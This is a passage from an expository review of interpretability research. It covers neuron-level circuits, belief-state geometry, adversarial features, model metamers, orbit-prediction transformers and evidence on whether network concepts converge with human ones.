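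Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with SAE features as building blocks for circuits, which are small sets of a network's parts that account for a behaviour. They tested whether Llama 3.1 8B scored the right verb higher after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars", where "have" is correct and "has" is not. They then set everything outside the circuit to its average activity and measured how much of the gap between the two verbs' scores remained. If "have" scores 4 points above "has" in the full model, 3.6 points above with the circuit alone, and the same as "has" with everything averaged, the circuit's faithfulness is 3.6 ÷ 4, or 90%.

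Earlier comparisons often used a layer's outputs, where the network has already mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with SAEs, and about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness.

The method selected 257 neurons for the question of which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which matched the steps that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude using learned features. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states, but changing the "state" group did not alter the top answer. Because Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons by their descriptions, the example shows only that part of the circuit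 is readable. They acknowledge that their circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily.

Cammarata's October estimate instead measured how many jobs a neuron has. It put roughly 90% of neurons at one main job, based on preliminary audits in which about 7% had two related jobs and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. By contrast, in a 2023 study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

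Cammarata also argues that neurons grow offshoots during training, and describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who had not seen this history might think the neuron had two separate functions.

Anthropic's November study, by Shone and Dunlap, found that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once and that its contribution to the output means roughly the same thing in most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested practical uses. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well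 than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Tigges and colleagues found that one model's prediction error rose by only 2.9% when they kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations and removed the rest. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same rise in error. The share needed fell with size, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so a person would have to read about twenty times as many per word or word piece as in the smallest.

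The case for SAEs now rests more on usefulness than on finding a model's true features. Leask and colleagues and Paulo and Belrose criticise the idea of canonical features but still consider SAEs useful. Arora's verb test found a tie between SAE features and neurons, so it doesn't show that SAE features are worse. SAEs also work on the residual stream, which has no neurons in the narrower sense. Analysing single neurons also assumes that a variable lines up with one neuron or a few. A continuous quantity, such as the orientation of a curve, is split across several neurons, just as it is split across several features in an SAE.

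Research groups are already adjusting. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of models, announced that it had added 8.6 million neurons from nine models (*The Residual Stream*, 2026). Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose models completely. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety within 18 months, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026).

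### Deriving the variables from the task

If researchers know exactly how the training data are generated, they can work out in advance what a good predictor must track. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, using hidden Markov processes, in which a hidden state changes at random and produces visible symbols.

Take a machine with two hidden modes, A and B. It prints 1 with a probability of 80% in mode A and 20% in mode B, and otherwise prints 0. After each symbol, it switches modes with a probability of 10%. An observer who starts with no idea of the mode and sees a 1 should first raise the probability of A to

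(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8,

and then allow for a switch, which gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Repeating this for each new symbol gives:

| Symbols so far | Probability of mode A | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 74% | 64% |
| 1, 1 | 84% | 70% |
| 1, 0 | 43% | 46% |
| 0, 1 | 57% | 54% |

The probability of mode A is the observer's belief. The last two rows have the same number of 1s so far but require different predictions, so that count, which an analyst might have probed for, is not enough to determine the prediction. An analyst might also have probed for the true mode, which the observer can never know for certain.

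A belief about two modes is a point on a line, and a belief about three is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one mode. For one process with three hidden states, Shai and colleagues calculated that the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. They trained a transformer to predict the process's symbols and fitted a linear map from its activations to the triangle, and the fractal appeared in the mapped activations. The linear map is a kind of probe, but its variables came from the theory of prediction instead of a list of familiar concepts, and few people would have thought to look for that shape.

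Beliefs can also contain more information than the next prediction requires. Suppose a process prints two random bits, then a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match, and starts again. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but a good predictor has to remember the first because the third depends on it. In a transformer trained on this process, Shai and colleagues could not recover all the beliefs from the last layer alone, but they could by combining several layers. This makes sense because the last layer is used only to predict the next bit, so it can merge beliefs that give the same prediction.

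The theory describes what information an ideal predictor needs but not how a particular network computes it. The observer above updates its beliefs one step at a time, while a transformer processes its whole input in a fixed number of layers. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski et al., 2025) adjusts the equations for this constraint and uses them to predict the different shapes that appear after the first attention layer.

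The main drawback is that researchers have to know the process that generates the data. They can write one down for artificial data, but nobody can for ordinary language. Researchers also need interventions to show that the network uses the beliefs.

### New words for machine concepts

Researchers who find an unfamiliar variable still need a way to talk about it. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining new words, both for machine concepts that people lack and for human concepts to teach machines. Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the vector that represents it, so the model behaves as before whenever the word is absent.

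In tests, one new word controlled the length of a model's answers and another made them more varied. People already have names for length and variety, so these results show that a new word can control a model, but not that it can capture a concept people lack.

A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), trained words for other behaviours, including flattery and wrong answers, and then asked the model what each word meant. A model's definition might be a plausible guess, so the researchers replaced the word with its definition in a prompt and measured whether it produced the same behaviour. Some definitions that passed contained what they call machine-only synonyms, words that seem to people unrelated to the trained word but have a similar effect on the model. One was "lack", which made answers shorter. These synonyms come closer to a concept that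 people do not share, though they may be only quirks of how the model responds to particular words.

Someone also has to choose the examples that teach the model a new word. For a concept nobody has named, they could use passages that activate an SAE feature, but the word would then have the same gaps as the feature. For instance, a word trained on the "starts with S" feature might not apply to "short".

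## Telling valid unfamiliar structure from shortcuts

An unfamiliar variable can suit a task better than the one people would use, as "mine" and "yours" did in Othello. It can also be a shortcut, a pattern that gives the right answers on the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. Researchers have debated this distinction for image patterns that people cannot see.

### Useful patterns that people cannot see

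An adversarial example is an input changed very slightly so that a network gets it wrong. For instance, a classifier that recognises a dog in a photograph may answer "cat" after changes to the pixels that no person would notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the changes often alter patterns that help to classify normal images, whereas many researchers had regarded such errors as flukes of training.

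They define a feature more broadly than interpretability researchers usually do, as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Let y be 1 for dogs and −1 for cats. A feature is useful if

the average of y · f(x) is above zero,

and robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an adversary makes the most harmful small change δ to every image:

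the average of min over δ of y · f(x + δ) is above zero.

A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second.

Suppose an image consists of 3,072 brightness values between 0 and 1. In pictures of dogs, the first half of the values are higher than average by 1/255 and the second half are lower by the same amount. In pictures of cats, the reverse is true. If each value also varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.2, nobody could see this pattern. But a sum that adds the first half and subtracts the second is about 12 above its average for dogs and 12 below for cats, while its random variation has a standard deviation of only 11, so the sum identifies the animal 86% of the time. Changing every value by 2/255 toward the other animal's pattern shifts the sum by 24, which gives a typical dog picture the sum of a typical cat picture and vice versa. The average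 of y · f(x) then falls from 0.74 to −0.74.

To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues took each training image, chose a target class, and made small changes until an ordinary classifier assigned the image to that class. They then labelled the image with the target class, so that a picture of a dog might have the label "cat". In one version they chose the targets at random. In another they used a fixed rule, such as always labelling dogs as cats. They trained new classifiers on these images alone and tested them on normal images with correct labels:

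| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. The result for fixed targets is the stronger evidence, although the accuracy is lower, because the visible content of those images consistently points to the wrong class. A classifier that learned from it would do worse than chance on normal images. The classifiers must have learned mostly from the small changes, and what they learned also applied to unaltered photographs.

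This also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the fixed-target images, and the types that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original adversarial examples.

### Replies and later explanations

According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), several initially sceptical research groups replicated and extended the experiment. Two of their findings limit the conclusion, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge both. Goh showed that a classifier can get a small part of its accuracy in the random-target version from visible features. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that could not be used to train a good classifier, so some adversarial examples do seem to be just bugs.

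In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are useful for other kinds of training. They made one set of images with mainly the non-robust features of an ordinary classifier, and another with the features of a classifier trained to resist adversarial changes. They trained networks on each set in four ways: with labels, by matching altered copies of the same image, by filling in hidden patches, and by removing noise. They then measured a linear probe's accuracy at classifying images from each network's activations, and divided it by the accuracy reached when the network was trained on normal images.

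For CIFAR-10, the lowest fraction across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones, compared with a little over 0.1 for guessing. For Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, non-robust features scored 0.645 when training used labels but at most 0.141 when it used altered copies or noise. Adversarial examples transferred well between different types of network trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the networks had the same design. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts" rather than real features.

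The experiments show that these patterns are much less widely useful than visible ones, but they don't show that the patterns are unreal. A faint pattern may predict an image's class but help little in filling in a hidden patch. A network that learns to match altered copies of an image may learn to ignore the pattern, because the alterations disrupt it. The disagreement is partly about whether "real" means predictive of the label or useful for many purposes.

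Other work, including *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) and *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), traces adversarial examples to superposition. The second paper points out that natural images activate few features at once, which keeps interference small, but an attacker can activate combinations that never occur naturally. For example, if five features have directions spaced evenly around a plane, activating one neighbor of an inactive feature gives that feature a false reading of 0.31, and activating both neighbors raises it to 0.62.

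On this account, the problem is how the network stores its features, and the features themselves may be ordinary. Interference alone does not obviously explain why new classifiers trained on the altered images learned to recognise normal ones. But the two explanations are compatible, and Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that non-robust features are the only cause.

### Images that a network cannot tell apart

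Adversarial examples show that networks respond to differences people cannot see, but networks can also ignore differences that are obvious to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, studied these ignored differences using model metamers, different inputs that produce almost the same activations at some stage of a network. The name comes from research on human perception, where metamers are physically different mixtures of light that look the same colour.

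To make a metamer, they recorded a network's activations for a natural image, then gradually changed random noise until it produced matching activations. In these networks, each stage depends only on the one before it, so once one stage matches, all later stages match too, including the network's answer. People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories.

Metamers from early stages still looked like the original images. But for all ten standard vision networks, people recognised metamers from later stages less accurately, and their accuracy was close to chance at the last stages. Many of these late metamers looked like noise, although they were constructed so that the network confidently classified them as objects. Two speech recognition networks gave similar results, and their late metamers sounded like noise.

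Feather and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. Networks trained without labels, and networks trained to rely less on texture, also produced metamers that were hard for people to recognise. Training networks to resist adversarial changes made their metamers easier to recognise, but not as easy as natural images. Among networks trained this way, the more resistant ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers, so unrecognisable metamers and vulnerability to adversarial changes are at least partly separate problems.

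*MAME* explains that metamers can reveal what a system responds to, because they must share it. They are a defect only if the network ignores differences that matter for its task. A network that only needs a rectangle's area can treat a 6-by-2 rectangle and a 4-by-3 one alike. The networks here do ignore differences that matter, since an image of noise does not show a dog, but they also never had to reject such images in training.

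Feather and colleagues also found that when people could not recognise one network's metamers, other networks usually could not either. This suggests that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network and not required by the task. Separately trained networks do, however, tend to learn similar non-robust features. Such agreement is evidence that a pattern comes from the data or the training method, but not that people should rely on it.

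### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler accurately predicted the positions of planets by describing their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained these ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law.

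The researchers trained the transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in position. They then applied what they call an inductive bias probe, which examines how a network learns new tasks rather than what its activations contain.

In Othello, for example, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers assign each board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the network (train it further) on a small sample of games, and record its predictions for other games. They repeat this with many random labellings. If the network generalises from the board, it should give the same prediction for two games with the same board, and often give different predictions for games with different boards. Both conditions are needed because a network that always answered 0 would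 satisfy only the first.

For orbits, they fine-tuned the transformer on 100 artificial tasks in which the answer depended on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. They also fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

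F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. The predicted forces were poor. When the researchers used a program to search for formulas that fitted the predictions, it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and another to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

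The results are good evidence that the transformer did not learn forces in a form it could easily reuse. But a program that has to fit a formula to inaccurate predictions will probably find a different one each time, so the five formulas are not necessarily five laws inside the network. The comparison was also uneven, because the force on a planet is proportional to its mass, and the comparison model received the masses while the transformer had to infer them from positions. Those positions contain almost no information about the masses, since a light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass. This difference cannot explain all of the errors, because the predictions were also poor in our own solar system, where a planet's mass stays the same and only its distance from the sun changes the force.

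*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation, that the original transformer lacked the accurate map of positions it would need to calculate distances and forces. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn which positions were close together. A linear probe on its embeddings explained only 86% of the variance in the coordinates.

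When Liu and colleagues gave new transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers, what the networks learned depended on how many past positions they could see. The table shows the approximate share of variance that linear probes explained:

| Positions visible | Shape of the ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.8% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 99.9% |

The network given 100 positions seems to have fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, as Kepler would have done, while the network given only two seems to have calculated the force, as Newton would have. The first network predicted future positions more accurately because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. A researcher who looked only for forces in that network would have found a weak trace of them and might have missed that fitting an ellipse better describes what it does.

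Liu and colleagues consider the Newtonian network closer to real understanding and speculate that it would cope better with unfamiliar situations. This is plausible because, if an asteroid changed a planet's course, a network that fitted an ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new one, while a network that used only the last two would recover almost immediately. But they did not test this speculation. They also used probes without interventions, so they did not establish that the networks use either set of variables.

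Vafa and colleagues found that their Othello networks tended to treat two different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. A network fine-tuned to reproduce the board often produced one with some wrong discs but the same legal moves. This alternative description of the board suits a network that only has to predict legal moves, but it is a poor basis for other questions. Networks that generalised more from the board did better on new tasks, such as judging which player had more discs. A linear probe can read almost the whole board from Othello-GPT, so a network may contain a variable and still not rely on it when it learns something new.

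### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose that ordinary training tends to produce fractured entangled representations. A representation is fractured when the network handles one regularity with separate mechanisms, and entangled when changing one property also disturbs unrelated ones. They call the opposite a unified factored representation, in which each regularity has a single mechanism and independent properties stay separate.

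Their main example comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture is produced by a small network that calculates the colour of a point from its coordinates. Users looked at 15 pictures at a time and chose which to breed from, and the program made small random changes to the chosen networks. One line of pictures eventually led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues then trained a second network of the same design, starting with random weights, to reproduce the skull point by point, and the two pictures look identical.

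Since each network's only input is a position, researchers can draw the activity of every neuron as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and some neurons correspond to parts such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained copy, the neurons show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing single weights in the Picbreeder network can make the skull open its mouth or wink, but similar changes in the copy distort the picture.

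One objection is that the copy may be just as orderly in other variables. Kumar and colleagues described the activations using a different set of directions, and also changed the weights in random directions, which does not depend on any choice of variables. The copy remained disorderly in both tests. The second test is more convincing because a linear change of directions can miss some kinds of order. In modular multiplication, for example, simple waves appeared only after Nguyen reordered the numbers.

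The comparison has other limits. Picbreeder's users looked for pictures that varied in interesting ways, so they indirectly selected for networks that respond well to small changes. The copy was trained to reproduce only one picture, so nothing in its training favored learning what skulls have in common. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on many skulls might produce a more unified representation.

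Their evidence from language models is weaker. GPT-3 added pencils, pens and erasers correctly but made mistakes with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make these mistakes. In 2025, an image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. Separate mechanisms for similar tasks could explain these failures, but so could gaps in the training data. The researchers also cite the local rules in Othello-GPT, some of which simply apply the game's rules to one pattern at a time.

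*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the hypothesis in causal terms: two representations can give the same outputs on ordinary data but respond differently to interventions. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) tries to encourage unified representations by training a network to keep its activations easy to compress. It also notes that researchers still lack a mechanistic understanding of the difference.

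### Does a unified representation help?

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested one practical consequence. Networks often lose old abilities when they learn something new, and the researchers expected unified networks to lose less. They built a network by hand to calculate

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x),

and trained other networks to produce the same V-shaped graph. They then fine-tuned all of them using only positive values of x, first to flatten the slope from 1 to 0.25 and then to restore it. After 20 rounds, they checked whether the left half of the graph was still correct. The hand-built network had changed only slightly, while the trained ones had forgotten much more.

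This worked only when the new task suited the representation. Changing the slope in one large step caused some forgetting even in the hand-built network, and training it on a saw-tooth pattern caused more. The Picbreeder networks behaved similarly. After training to open and close the skull's mouth, the original network kept the rest of the face intact, but the copies did not. All of them forgot a lot when trained to paint an X on one side of the skull.

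Most of the new pictures came from changing a single weight in the Picbreeder networks, which gave those networks an advantage. Lehman and Stanley therefore also used an image editor to make skulls with a smaller nose or a different open mouth. The Picbreeder network still forgot less, though some pictures they tried worked better than others. The experiments support a link between orderly representations and less forgetting in small networks, but they provide little evidence about large ones.

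### Where the tests of validity disagree

The three tests of validity (prediction, use and new inputs) give different verdicts on these cases:

| Case | Prediction | Use | New inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features | Networks can learn them, but people cannot describe them | Yes | Work on new photographs, fail on altered ones |
| Late stages with metamers | "Shows a dog" wrongly excludes some noise | Yes | Work on photographs, fail on synthetic images |
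| Ellipses in orbit networks | The shape of the ellipse matches the activations | Not tested | Untested when something disturbs the orbit |
| Copy of the skull | Most neurons have no simple description | Yes | None, since training covered the whole picture |

Whether a network uses a variable is the least informative of the three tests here, because networks rely on shortcuts as much as on sound variables. A variable can fail the prediction test because of the limits of human perception, as non-robust features do. The failure still matters in practice, because people cannot check by eye whether such a feature is misleading the network.

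The result of the third test depends on which inputs are new. New photographs from the same source can show that a pattern is more than a coincidence in the training set, but not that it will hold when people take or alter the pictures differently. Similarly, an effect of how one laboratory handles blood could appear in every new sample from that laboratory. The skull has no new inputs, and its two networks behave differently only when researchers change their weights. For such cases, fine-tuning on a related task is a useful fourth test, as long as the task suits more than one reasonable description.

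A perfectly orderly representation can still be wrong. Lehman and Stanley point out that between −1 and 1, the graph of |x| matches part of a repeating triangular wave. At 1.5, |x| is 1.5 but the wave is 0.5. A network could represent either function in a unified way, and no test between −1 and 1 could show which is right. Researchers would need data from outside that range or other knowledge of what produced the graph.

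## How far machine and human concepts agree

Most of the networks described so far became well known because their variables surprised someone, so we can't use them to estimate how often network and human concepts differ. After reviewing the evidence in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. To learn more about how common each kind is, researchers compare many models with one another and with people.

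### Why concepts might converge

One reason to expect agreement is that the world may favour some concepts over others. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, describes an abstraction as a summary of the information in one part of the world that is relevant far away. For example, someone planning a journey needs to know where the station is, but not the position of each brick. According to Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, most human concepts work this way, and a wide range of minds and machines arrive at roughly the same ones. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, Wentworth stresses that the structure of the world is separate from the internal structure of a system, so it is a substantial claim that the system's structure reflects the world's.

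Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that a certain condition guarantees a limited kind of agreement. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but may explain them with different hidden variables. In a gas at a steady temperature, divided into widely separated chunks, any one chunk is enough to work out the temperature, and once we know the temperature, one chunk gives no further information about another. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent. If Alice uses one, Bob's variables must determine its value as long as they account for everything the chunks have in common, because the chunks must share anything that Alice could learn from each of them alone.

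The guarantee is weaker than the hypothesis because many sets of observations have no natural latent, and because Bob may store the information in a different form, such as the logarithm of the temperature. Before this proof, Erik, Leon and Lawrence had criticised the research programme's progress in *Natural Abstractions*. Wentworth largely agreed in *Brief responses to the critiques* that several key claims lacked theoretical support.

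In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that as neural networks improve, they represent data in increasingly similar ways, even if some learn from images and others from text. Among 78 vision models, those that could handle more tasks had more similar representations. Language models that predicted text better also had representations more similar to those of vision models.

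Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why different models might learn similar representations: fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove that in an idealised world where every event has exactly one image and one description, image and text models trained with certain methods would learn the same similarities. These methods represent two items as similar if they occur together more often than chance would predict, and those statistics would be the same for images and text.

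### Counting shared neighbours

To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues used pictures with captions from Wikipedia. For each picture i, let A(i) be the k pictures whose activations are closest to it in the vision model, and let B(i) be the pictures belonging to the k captions closest to its own caption in the language model. The similarity score is

the average over i of |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k,

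where |A(i) ∩ B(i)| is the number of pictures in both sets. Huh and colleagues used k = 10, so if the models agree on three of a picture's ten neighbours, that picture scores 0.3. With 1,024 pictures, unrelated models would score about 0.01.

The highest score between a language model and a vision model was about 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the score reflects poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

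### Doubts about the measures

Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the overall pattern of similarities among all inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that CKA scores are higher for wider networks, even on unrelated random data. Researchers often report only the best match between any two layers, which raises the scores of deeper networks because they have more layers to choose from. Since larger networks are usually wider and deeper, they can seem to converge even if they do not.

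Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions many times to find a threshold that mismatched pairs rarely exceed, then rescaling the scores so that the threshold counts as 0. With a threshold of 0.4, for instance, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.17. When they applied this to 204 pairs of models, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree about which inputs are close to each other, but not about the distances between them or the overall layout.

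In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also question the agreement about neighbours. In a set of 1,024 pictures, a picture's ten nearest neighbours are about the closest 1%, and some are not very similar to it because the set contains nothing closer. When they added more pictures, up to 15 million, the score for one pair of a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. With more pictures to choose from, a vision model might match a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the car's caption with one about the same make.

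A score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the score expected by chance, so the two representations are clearly related. But identical representations would agree regardless of the number of pictures. When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of pictures as neighbours, the score stayed stable, which suggests that the models share broad categories.

They also found that, among recent language models, higher scores on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge no longer went with greater similarity to vision models. The earlier trend partly continued on two of the original measures of language ability.

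Missing detail in the captions explains only part of the gap. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to about 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share coarse structure but organise fine detail differently. Their own figures support this less clearly than the neighbour test does. For the order of similarities within a category, agreement between image and text models reached 77% to 85% of the level between vision models. For similarities between whole categories, it was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models.

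Some of the similarity may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights, but 0.612 between trained ones. Width alone cannot explain the difference, since training does not change a model's width. The paper concludes that trained models share a representation of their inputs but not the reasoning that follows.

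Researchers still disagree about how to interpret these results. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what models converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the agreement may be spurious correlation. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) shows that researchers can raise or lower agreement by choosing particular images. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), the training procedure and objective determine which tests of similarity independently trained models reliably pass. These studies support the claim that models share many rough categories, but not the claim that they are approaching a single representation.

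### Choosing the odd one out

Models that agree with one another may still disagree with people. To compare models with people, researchers often show people three pictures and ask which is the odd one out. The largest collection of such judgements, THINGS, covers 1,854 objects and contains 4.7 million answers. *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that the answers came from 12,340 people and that the questions have no correct answer.

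A network can classify images accurately and still disagree with human judgements. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found a correlation of only 0.099 between networks' accuracy on ImageNet and their agreement with people. The training objective significantly affected this agreement, but the network's design did not seem to.

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues looked for the properties behind the choices. For VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, they found the two pictures with the most similar activations in each set of three and counted the third as the network's choice of odd one out. They then described each object with a short list of non-negative numbers that best predicted the network's choices, and did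 the same for people's choices. The lists had 70 numbers, or dimensions, for the network and 68 for people.

Two experts judged whether each dimension was visual, such as "round", or semantic, such as "food-related", without knowing which dimensions came from people. Most human dimensions were semantic, while the network's were more often visual or mixed. Four other networks showed the same bias, though it was weaker in CLIP, which learns from images and their captions.

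Mahner and colleagues found an overall correlation of 0.55 between the object similarities of VGG-16 and those of people. Some individual dimensions matched much better, with correlations of up to 0.80, but even these could differ in meaning. The network's closest match to the human "animal" dimension was low for some animals and high for some cages and mesh. The researchers also removed dimensions one at a time to see which mattered most for each choice. In a sizable fraction of cases, the network and people chose the same picture, but different dimensions drove the choice.

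However, VGG-16 never learned to choose the odd one out. The researchers calculated its choices from all its activations, so the properties with the largest effect on the activations counted most, and these may be the easiest to learn. The network may therefore still have the semantic information, even though visual properties dominate its similarities.

### Broad categories

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, tested whether vision models capture broad categories, and then adjusted the models to match people better. *Nature* published the study in 2025. The researchers collected new odd-one-out judgements at three levels, from 473 people according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Some sets contained three objects from very different categories, others three from the same category, and others two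 from one category and one from another. A model agreed with people if it made the same choice as the majority, so guessing would give 33%:

| Pictures | Models before | Models after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–93% | Up to 93% | 89% |

The models could usually distinguish one category from another, but some scored barely above chance when judging which of three very different things belonged together. One model placed lizards near plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Two older general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision models.

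Muttenthaler and colleagues first fitted a linear transformation of one model's activations to the THINGS judgements. They then used the transformed model to generate judgements for many more pictures and fine-tuned other models on those judgements. The fine-tuned models represented lizards as closer to other animals than before. When pictures came from very different categories, these models matched the majority answer more often than people typically agreed with one another. This is possible because a model can learn the typical answer, which individual people often don't give.

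The linear transformation raised the first model's agreement with human judgements on THINGS to 61.7%, close to the estimated maximum of 66.7%. Much of the information behind those judgements was therefore already in the model, but had too little weight in its similarities.

The adjustment also improved performance in 32 of 40 tests in which the models classified images after seeing one labelled example of each class. This suggests that the broad categories are useful as well as familiar, although people chose the classes in these tests, which gave an advantage to representations closer to the human one.

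### Categories of words

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, made a similar comparison for language models. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, from 1970s psychology experiments. They sorted each model's vectors for the items into as many clusters as there were human categories, then compared the clusters with the categories using a score that is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match.

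All 40-plus models did better than chance. The average score was about 0.45 for the models' input vectors and 0.55 for their best layers. The highest score mentioned, 0.60, came from BERT-large, which is far smaller than most of the others. Older word embeddings such as Word2Vec and GloVe did almost as well as modern models, so simple statistics about which words occur together may account for much of the agreement.

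The models did worse at judging how typical an item is of its category. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a bat, but most models' judgments had a correlation below 0.2 with such ratings.

Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress concepts more than people do. They scored each grouping by adding the information that the groups give about individual items to the spread of the vectors within each group, and they counted a lower total as more efficient. Sorting eight items into two groups of four gives 1 bit of information about each item. Sorting them into four groups of two gives 2 bits but usually leaves less spread. The models' groupings were more efficient than human categories. Shani and colleagues suggest that people keep extra detail because it helps them reason flexibly.

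This comparison favours the models because the spread depends on distances between their own vectors, and the clustering method, k-means, chooses groups that keep this spread small. Human categories would probably score worse even if people organised their concepts just as efficiently in other terms.

### Similar groupings, different variables

Two systems can agree perfectly about which things are similar and still use different variables. Rotating all the activations can change what every neuron represents, but it does not change similarity measures based on dot products.

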